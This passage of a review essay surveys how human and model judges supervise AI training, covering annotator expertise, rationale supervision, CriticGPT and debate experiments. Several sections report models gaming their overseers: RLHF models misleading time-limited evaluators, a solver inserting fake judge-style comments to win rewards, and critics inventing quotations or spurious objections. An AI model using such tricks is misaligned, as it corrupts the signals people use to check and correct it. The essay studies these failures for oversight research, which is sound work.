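RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF than before, so carelessness doesn't explain this result. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After RLHF, some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while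 the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first.

The reward in the first row came from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, but the resulting model was about as good at getting wrong answers accepted as the one trained on ordinary chat users' preferences. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. More careful human judgements therefore didn't prevent this problem in this study, though the two rewards based on human judgements also differed in other ways. The study measured the accuracy of evaluators' verdicts but didn't vary their skill, so it can't show how much better specialists would have done.

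### When experts and lay readers prefer different answers

On questions of taste, experts and non-experts can reach opposite verdicts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs imitate well-known authors in up to 450 words. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work.

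The table gives the share of comparisons in which each group chose the AI excerpt. The study reports odds ratios for both fine-tuned and prompted AI text, but overall percentages only for fine-tuned text. The percentages for prompted text are calculated from its odds ratios, using the relation between odds ratios and percentages in the fine-tuned results.

| AI text and question | Trained writers | General readers |
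|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, better writing | about 27% | about 57% |
| Prompted model, closer to the author's style | about 29% | about 51% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books, better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

A judge model trained on the general readers' verdicts would learn a mild preference for the prompted AI text, while one trained on the writers' verdicts would learn a strong preference against it. Nineteen general readers and three trained writers judged each pair of this kind, so pooling all their votes would usually hide the writers' view. The general readers also agreed with one another much less than the writers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, agreement on the quality of the prompted texts was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among writers.

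Good prose has no objective standard, so these results show people's preferences, not their accuracy. They suggest that the writers noticed something the general readers missed or didn't mind. The more confidently a detection program identified a prompted text as AI-written, the less the writers liked it, partly because such texts had more clichés. General readers didn't penalise these texts. The program detected only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned excerpts, and the writers preferred those to their own peers' work. Their standards as readers were evidently higher than what their group could write in this exercise. This matters because the annotator ceiling depends on how well people judge answers, not on how well they could have written them.

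### How HelpSteer collects verdicts and reasons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) describes how Nvidia collected the predecessor of HelpSteer3. The contractor Scale AI gave each pair of answers to three to five annotators. They rated the difference from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better), with no option for a tie, or they marked both answers invalid. The guidelines prioritized following the user's instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to search the internet if unsure about a fact. They explained each rating in a free-text box with little guidance on what to write, and their explanations averaged about four sentences. HelpSteer3 later shortened explanations to one or two sentences and added the specialist groups described earlier.

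The annotators' raw ratings agreed only moderately, scoring 0.489 on a scale similar to the one above but with larger penalties for large disagreements. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarded the pair if those were more than two points apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rating rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

This filter removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the only expert's rating. Suppose three annotators find the second answer slightly or clearly better and rate the pair 1, 1 and 2. A fourth notices that this answer contains an invented medical dose and rates the pair −3. The filter drops the −3 as an outlier, and the label becomes 1. The average of all four ratings would have rounded to zero, which would at least have kept the pair out of training. HelpSteer3 uses the same rule. It also removes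 any pair for which even one annotator marked both answers invalid, so a specialist who sees that both are wrong can remove the pair but can't teach the judge why.

High agreement after filtering is weak evidence of expertise. Wang, Zeng and colleagues partly attribute HelpSteer3's high agreement to their strict recruitment. But agreement was 0.894 in the specialist science group and 0.896 in the general group, which had lower entry requirements.

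### Does asking for reasons help?

Having to explain a choice could make annotators look more closely, and it does help researchers find people who aren't trying. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for two or three sentences of explanation and flagged readers whose explanations were generic, off topic or at odds with their choice. They also excluded people who used AI to write the explanations. But every annotator in that study and in the HelpSteer projects had to give reasons, so we can't tell from the results whether the labels would have been worse without that requirement. A fair test would randomly assign annotators either to explain their verdicts or not to, give both groups equal time, and use pairs with known answers.

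Asking judge models for reasons seems to do little to bring their verdicts closer to people's. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, giving a separate verdict and reason for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The study then tested twelve judge models on the same pairs. Requesting a rationale did not consistently improve the models' agreement with people, and the models could write reasons that fitted their own verdicts even when people disagreed with them.

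In 10 per cent of the pairs, the annotator preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another, which a single verdict would have hidden. Annotators also called 95 per cent of the French pairs equally natural, but only 2.5 per cent of the Hindi ones. The answers may account for some of this gap, but it is so large that the annotators probably also had different thresholds for reporting a difference. A judge trained on these labels would learn those thresholds along with any expertise the annotators had.

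Accurate reasons can also fail to help the model trained on them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer comparisons. It scored 90.0 when trained to output only the better answer's number, and 88.1 when trained to write the annotators' full justifications. Training on the justifications raised the score slightly on difficult general conversations (82.2 against 80.0), the category closest to the annotators' own work, but lowered it in maths and coding (84.9 against 90.9). With one justification per pair instead of up to three, the score on difficult conversations fell to 71.7, so seeing several people explain the same preference evidently helped.

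Part of the loss may come from the training method and not from the quality of the reasons. If a training example has a label of one token (a word or part of a word) and 99 tokens of explanation, the label makes up only 1 per cent of what the model is trained to predict. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, using Chinese language tasks and model-written reasons. Their smallest model averaged 73.4 after training on labels alone and 61.3 when it learned to give reasons before the label. When they calculated the errors on labels and reasons separately and added them, it scored 77.0. A comparison without this correction could make an expert's careful explanation look useless.

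### Do experts who agree on a verdict agree on the reasons?

Suppose there are six sound arguments for a court ruling, and two lawyers each pick three at random. On average, their lists will share one and a half arguments, so each lawyer will match only half of the other's list even though neither has made a mistake. A judge model scored against one lawyer's list could likewise lose half its credit even if all its arguments are sound. Law is a good place to look for this problem because courts publish both their verdicts and their reasons.

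In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students rated GPT-5.4's analysis of freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The students could see the court's own reasoning, and they scored how fully the model carried out each of the four steps of the usual legal test on a five-point scale. Their scores were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time, but their agreement after correction for chance was only 0.09.

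Raina and colleagues point out that nearly all the scores were high, which makes chance agreement likely and a high agreement score, once corrected for chance, hard to reach. All three students also ranked the three prompts that the researchers tried in the same order, so they did broadly agree. But a training reward has to distinguish a good rationale from a slightly worse one for the same case, and these scores would be a poor guide to that.

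The scores also barely correlated (0.08) with whether the model predicted the court's ruling correctly. This is partly because verdicts were easy to guess. The court found a violation in 77 per cent of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have matched the model's accuracy with two of the three prompts.

A case about a Turkish prisoner shows what an expert's reasons can add. The court accepted restrictions on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners because staff could not reasonably check large amounts of it for hidden messages. Both of the model's analyses shown to the students scored only 2 for weighing the restriction against the prisoner's rights. According to Raina and colleagues, the model missed the court's practical understanding of how a prison has to run. Training a judge model only on the verdict would give it no basis for connecting the ruling with the workload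 of prison staff.

Even experts who know the verdict may need a lot of discussion before they agree on what supports it. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), four legal experts wrote guidelines for deciding whether passages from a case support the court's finding. They worked through twelve pilot decisions in four rounds, resolving their disagreements and revising the guidelines each time. In the main study, one expert checked passages that two extraction techniques had selected to explain a classifier's predictions. The expert found them neither supportive nor sufficient in nine of ten cases for one technique and seven of ten for the other. Many of the passages were broken fragments, so this result mostly reflects problems with the techniques and shows little about disagreement between lawyers.

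*AnnoCaseLaw* (Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) compared models with final-year law students who marked important passages in 471 American negligence opinions. The best models scored about 80 out of 100 at finding the passages that stated the facts or the outcome, but only about 55 at finding those that applied the law to the facts. Leading commercial models recovered about 75 per cent of the reasoning that the students marked, but they also marked a lot that the students hadn't. Only one student annotated each opinion, so it isn't clear whether a second student would have agreed with the first any more than the models did.

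None of these legal studies reports how much two experts' own reasons for the same verdict overlap, so the question raised earlier about HelpSteer3's annotators is unanswered for lawyers too.

### Comparing judges trained by experts and by crowd workers

None of the studies above compares a judge model trained on experts' reasons with the same model trained on crowd workers' reasons. HelpSteer3 has both specialist and general annotators, but they worked on different prompts, so a difference between judges trained on their reasons could come from the subject matter.

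A direct test would have experts and crowd workers judge the same pairs and write reasons of similar length. On pairs where the groups agree on the verdict, researchers could train one judge model with the experts' reasons and another with the crowd's, keeping the labels identical. Any difference between the models would come from the reasons. A third model trained on labels alone would show whether either set of reasons helps at all. On the remaining pairs, each group's reasons support a different verdict, so researchers would have to compare labels and reasons together. They should also compare the groups at equal budgets, since a physician's fee for one pair might pay for crowd workers to judge many.

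The test set needs reliable answers and must include pairs that the experts got wrong. GPQA Diamond, the harder subset of GPQA, is unsuitable because it contains only the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. It therefore leaves out the cases where a judge could do better than those experts.

The test would also have to be large, because rationale supervision has often changed judges' accuracy by only about two percentage points. If two judges prefer different answers on 15 per cent of pairs, researchers would need about 3,000 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point difference. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

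### A higher limit

The evidence so far suggests that better annotators raise the limit on what a judge can learn from people, possibly by a lot, but don't remove it. The experts still got 35 per cent of GPQA's questions wrong, or 26 per cent after the adjustment, and a judge can learn to repeat their systematic mistakes. Similarly, the part of Yao and colleagues' upper bound that comes from a supervisor's systematic bias disappears only if the supervisor has no such bias.

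Experts can also adopt mistakes from the models they are supposed to correct. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. They were more accurate with the model's help, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have. If a developer collects expert labels this way, the labels will include some of the model's errors. HelpSteer3's ban on language models guards against this, but it also denies annotators help that would improve many of their verdicts.

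Developers can test whether experts still have something to add by asking them to improve a model's answers. Physicians did this with successive generations of models for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses a related design, in which nine primary care physicians write treatment plans and revise them after reading an AI system's advice. The researchers sort the revisions into useful additions and harmful changes. Sorting physicians' edits to a model's answers the same way would show when harmful changes begin to outnumber useful ones. At that point, more reasons from the same physicians would probably teach a judge little about that kind of question.

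Somebody still has to decide which edits are improvements. HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as lists of specific criteria, each worth positive or negative points. A physician can score answers more consistently with such a list than by general impression, but an answer earns no points for an improvement the list omits.

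## Can people or weaker models check reasons they could not have written?

Few people can factorise a large number, but anyone with a calculator can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Many plans for overseeing advanced AI assume that reasons for judging an answer good or bad are also easier to check than to produce. For example, an annotator may not notice that an answer gives the wrong date for a treaty, but can look it up in a minute once somebody points out the error. If the assumption usually holds, people could oversee a model using reasons they would never have thought of. Training a judge model to match human rationales makes no use of people's ability to check such reasons, because it rewards only the reasons that annotators thought of themselves.

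Critiques are not always easier to judge than answers. Saunders and colleagues point out that questions about how to solve climate change may lead to economic questions that are just as hard. In their experiments, people agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful about 75 per cent of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better.

### Flaws that annotators overlooked

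Saunders and colleagues trained their 2022 critic by imitation, so, as they note, it was unlikely to write a critique that no annotator would have written. It still helped annotators from the pool that had supplied its training data. To check that people weren't just accepting the model's suggestions, the researchers asked some annotators to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other annotators found the flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques.

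The people who had planted the flaws also judged which critiques were valid. Annotators found an average of 0.96 valid critiques per summary with the model's help and 0.62 without it. The share of valid critiques barely changed (71 per cent with help, 73 per cent without), so the number of invalid critiques must have risen too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

A model that imitates annotators can therefore help them notice more than they do alone. This is probably because people often miss flaws they could have spotted, especially in a long text, and the model offered up to eight suggestions. This gain in thoroughness doesn't show that people can check reasons they could not have written, because the annotators knew enough to write these critiques themselves.

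The same project measured whether the model could detect flaws that it didn't mention. The researchers chose between two summaries written by the model, using either its own estimate of whether each was flawed or people's ratings of how serious its criticisms of each were. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better summaries, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. In tests on addition and on school reading exams, however, the critiques worked better than the estimates. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model's estimate can reflect something other than a flaw it left unmentioned. For instance, the model might recognise the writing style of an annotator whose summaries tend to be poor.

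### Rating critiques instead of copying them

Two years later, another OpenAI team used RLHF instead of imitation. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer code, using people's rankings of critiques that models had written. A critic trained this way can learn to report a bug that no rater would have found, provided that raters recognise the bug when they read about it.

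The raters needed help judging critiques. A contractor usually inserted a subtle bug into a program and described it, then ranked critiques of that program. The researchers told contractors to choose a bug that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. When the researchers used only unmodified programs, raters agreed with each other less, and the resulting critics did much worse in automated tests. People were evidently better at recognising a correct critique when they already knew what the bug was.

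The method resembles imitation because the contractor's description of the bug serves as a reference rationale, but it gives the critic more freedom than imitation would. Contractors could credit the critic for finding a problem they hadn't planted, and they occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful than their own description.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes a model had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass. A programmer could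 easily miss this, but can test it in seconds after reading the comment.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated as flawless, most of which contained no code. Where the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second annotator lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer that far only 6 per cent of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that the critic had picked out. These readers had also just read an argument against the answer, which may have wrongly persuaded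 some of them.

### Two models arguing, or one

A person who reads one critique hears only one side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models should argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. Later researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions.

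In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each debater defended an assigned answer for three rounds and could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it. In consultancy, a single model defended an assigned answer, which was right half the time. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same word limit.

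| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

With debate, people who hadn't read the stories did about as well as the readers in an earlier study, who scored 89 per cent. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

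Consultancy in this form is easy to beat, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50 per cent. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that it resembles the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In an earlier experiment with human consultants, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

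Khan and colleagues' judges benefited from reasons they could not have written, since they had never seen the story. But they lacked information, not ability, and the quotation checker did part of the verifying for them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of disadvantage across nine sets of questions, using models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Debate also helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. But on subjects such as maths and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, weaker judges did little or no better with a debate than by answering alone. Much of debate's early success therefore seems to have come from passing on hidden evidence.

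Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judges were then as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones, so training a model on their verdicts would reward its mistakes. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

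In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Neither side had access to hidden evidence.

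| Experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same statements before and after | 41.3% | 57.6% | *p* = 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | *p* = 1.0 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | *p* = 1.0 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low for a question with two options. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and random guessing could plausibly produce 53. The debate group also started about ten points behind the consultancy group and finished about nine points ahead, but the margin of error on that final lead is about 15 points.

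The experiment in the third row tests whether people revise their general belief or only their view of the statement under debate. For example, participants might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related questions wasn't significantly better than chance, so it remains unproven that the benefit carries over to them. Carro and colleagues conclude that it does, since accuracy was nearly the same in both debate experiments.

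Pooling judgements helped more. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. People were also more accurate when they were confident. Across the debate experiments, they were right 61 per cent of the time overall and 74 per cent of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could therefore use only the confident verdicts, but many of the hardest cases would then have no label.

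An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern on a more divisive subject. It asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher for those who saw a debate than for those who had a consultant. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

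The consultancies show how people respond to a single argument. In the 83 sessions where a judge who was initially wrong heard a consultant argue for the right answer, 75 per cent of the judges changed their minds. In the 140 sessions where a judge who was initially right heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer, 51 per cent did. People were more open to correct arguments, but not by much. If the two situations were equally common, only about 60 per cent of the changes would be towards the right answer.

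### When can a weaker model use a critique?

Developers would prefer to use models as judges, because people are slow and expensive. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent for the small open model Gemma-3-4B.

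Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had a strong model solve programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. A second copy of the strong model then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker judge read the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge read only the solver's defense of its own answer. No model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong, which makes this a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy setup.

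The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
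| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gain in the first row also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

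Whether a critique helps depends on whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so even a judge that is very weak at the task itself can benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, but it could check an objection such as "this rule fails on the second example" by looking at the second example. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is useful in training because the policy model learns mistakes from wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

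When the judge used the critique, its score was within three points of the critic's. The judge could therefore draw on the critic's knowledge but added little to it.

### What happens when the models learn to win?

The models in these experiments did not learn from the judge's verdicts. In real training they would, and they could learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution without seeing the correct answer. If six of the eight accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also wrote critiques of the solutions, and its reward as critic was one minus the solver's reward, or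 0.25 in this example.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. One trick was to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, which appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and less.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 for a model trained on known answers. Debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap between those last two figures, but this is only about two percentage points. The stability is more valuable, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

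These results depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but they concede that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply offset much of this damage. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

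A debater who knows the judge's systematic errors can exploit them in much the same way. Theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, shows that such errors could let a dishonest debater win and suggests that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. In Carro and colleagues' tests, discussion improved the verdicts of seven-member panels of different models, but not those of panels of copies of one model.

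### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

People can appear to supervise a model well without checking its reasons. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, described earlier, found that people who could talk to a model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts. On the specialised exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants did best when they hadn't consulted it at all. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, we might expect longer conversations to have helped.

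Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of the questions, and the model is right on 70 per cent of the questions the person knows and 70 per cent of the rest. The pair will be right 79 per cent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), which is better than either alone. But the person catches none of the model's mistakes on the questions they don't know. Once the model also knows everything the person knows, the pair does no better than the model, and the person's approval carries no information.

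The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues say only that deference may explain some of the gains. They found no such pattern in the questions about long stories, where participants had too little time to read the text and would rarely have known the answer beforehand.

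Their own experiment tested this more directly. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

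Doing research also raised people's confidence in the model's answers, though by less when the answers were wrong. One participant reasoned that the model must be right because nothing in the search results specifically disputed its answer. The list was meant to prevent this, but specialists who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

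Simply deferring to the model is therefore an important baseline. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that just argued for its own answer. The human studies by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues don't provide this comparison, because their consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

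### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

A rationale can change people's minds even when it contains no new evidence and they know the subject well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used everyday questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each possible answer. The argument against "bedroom", for example, was that many people share one. People then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 to 5.

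An argument in favor raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.45 points, and an argument against lowered the rating of right answers by more than a point. On one of the two question sets, wrong answers with an argument for them were rated higher on average (2.81) than right answers with an argument against them (2.72).

Showing both arguments together did not restore people's original judgement. Without any arguments, right answers scored about 1.9 points higher than wrong ones on average. With both arguments, they still scored higher, but only by about 1.2 points. This may be a reasonable response, since almost any everyday claim has exceptions, and people were rating plausibility rather than choosing an answer. But a judge who finds everything somewhat plausible gives a weaker training signal, and the rationales here caused confusion on questions that people can answer well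 without help.

In the debates that worked best, the judge had something to check, such as a verified quotation or a counterexample to a proposed rule. GPT-4o's remark about shared bedrooms is true of some bedrooms, but checking it doesn't settle which answer is better.

### Reasons people can write and reasons they can verify

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study tested whether the critic lacked good reasons or the judge failed to recognise them. The researchers trained the critic using the correct answers to the maths problems. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for saying whether they were right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could therefore tell which solutions were wrong, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for the critic to learn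 from.

The judges in these studies could therefore use reasons they could not have written. Khan and colleagues' judges had never seen the stories, and Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of the puzzles, yet both made good use of a stronger model's reasons. The judges were limited by what they could verify, which depended heavily on the task and the tools available. Recchia and colleagues' participants had the internet and 20 minutes per question, and that wasn't enough for questions about surgery or evidence law.

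This limit won't automatically keep rising as critics improve. Elasky and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games, including debate, and found that in all four the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw became stronger. Elasky and colleagues' condition is that the critic should know more than the judge and that the judge should be able to check what the critic says. A better critic will more easily meet the first part, but the second may become harder to meet.

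Matching human rationales limits a judge model more than human ability requires, because annotators can sometimes confirm a flaw they failed to notice. A developer could instead show annotators the judge's additional reasons and reward the judge for those they confirm. CriticGPT's success suggests that this is practical for code, at least when raters have a known bug to guide them.

Rewarding people's approval instead of matching would also introduce a risk that the judge invents flaws. An invented flaw is unlikely to appear in an annotator's notes, so a matching reward gives the judge little incentive to make one up, however convincing it sounds. If the reward depends on approval, a convincing invention earns as high a reward as a real flaw. Matching tends to produce omissions, but these are easier for a reader to notice than the persuasive falsehoods that approval can produce. Scoring critiques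 by their validity would avoid both problems if somebody could establish it.

None of these studies measured both of the numbers needed to compare the two risks. Researchers could ask annotators to list the flaws in a set of answers, then show them a model's list that mixes real and invented flaws and ask which ones they accept. The share of real flaws that annotators confirm but had not listed would indicate what is lost by matching human rationales. The share of invented flaws they accept would indicate what matching protects against. Researchers should repeat the second step after training the model to win approval, because annotators would then probably accept a larger share of the invented flaws.

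## Which standards of judgement can imitation pass on?

Suppose an annotator writes that answer B is worse because its second paragraph gives the wrong year for a treaty. A judge model trained on this note could learn the right year. It could also learn to pick out a specific claim, check it, say where the mistake is, and treat the mistake as more serious than a clumsy sentence. Unlike the year, this method also works for treaties the annotator has never heard of.

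The best argument for imitating human rationales is that a judge could learn such standards from people and apply them with knowledge that people lack. An editor who knows little physics can teach a physicist to support every claim. In Moniri and Hassani's theory, the weak teacher likewise supplies the easy part of a task and the student supplies the hard part. If judges learn this way, annotators' mistakes and omissions would matter less, because the standards would still be useful on questions beyond the annotators' knowledge.

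### What kinds of reasons do trained judges give?

Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted their judges' reasons into three groups. Evidence-grounded reasons point to something in an answer, such as the location of an error. Criterion-grounded reasons sound professional but don't locate the error, as in "the code has a logical error". The rest are generic remarks or comments on style, for example that one answer is more detailed. Even before training, most of the model's reasons cited evidence. Outcome supervision shifted its reasons towards the other two groups, while the combined reward for reasons and verdicts raised the evidence-grounded share to 98.7 per cent.

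The team also had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for seven flaws. The biggest change was in one-sided praise, or praising one answer without comparing it with the other. This flaw appeared in 17.8 per cent of reasons before training, 62.0 per cent after outcome supervision and 0.05 per cent after training with the combined reward. Outcome supervision also produced more remarks that were only about style and more claims that nobody could check against the answers. Under the combined reward, uncheckable claims almost disappeared, and remarks about style returned to roughly their original level.

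Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the outcome-supervised judge often picked a winner first and then praised it. Doing so didn't reduce the reward for its verdicts, which was nearly the same as the other judge's throughout training.

RM-NLHF had a similar effect on critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues counted 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in their judge's critiques and 1,633 in those of an outcome-supervised judge. The RM-NLHF judge used words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less often. The larger vocabulary suggests that the judge fitted its critiques to individual answers instead of following a template, although its more negative wording may only mean that it is harsher.

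These changes are partly due to how the researchers designed the rewards, not to imitation alone. The Qwen team's filtered checklists and strict matching give little credit for praise or vague complaints, so the judge learned a stricter standard than the annotators had always followed. This is useful for developers, who can choose which human standards to pass on.

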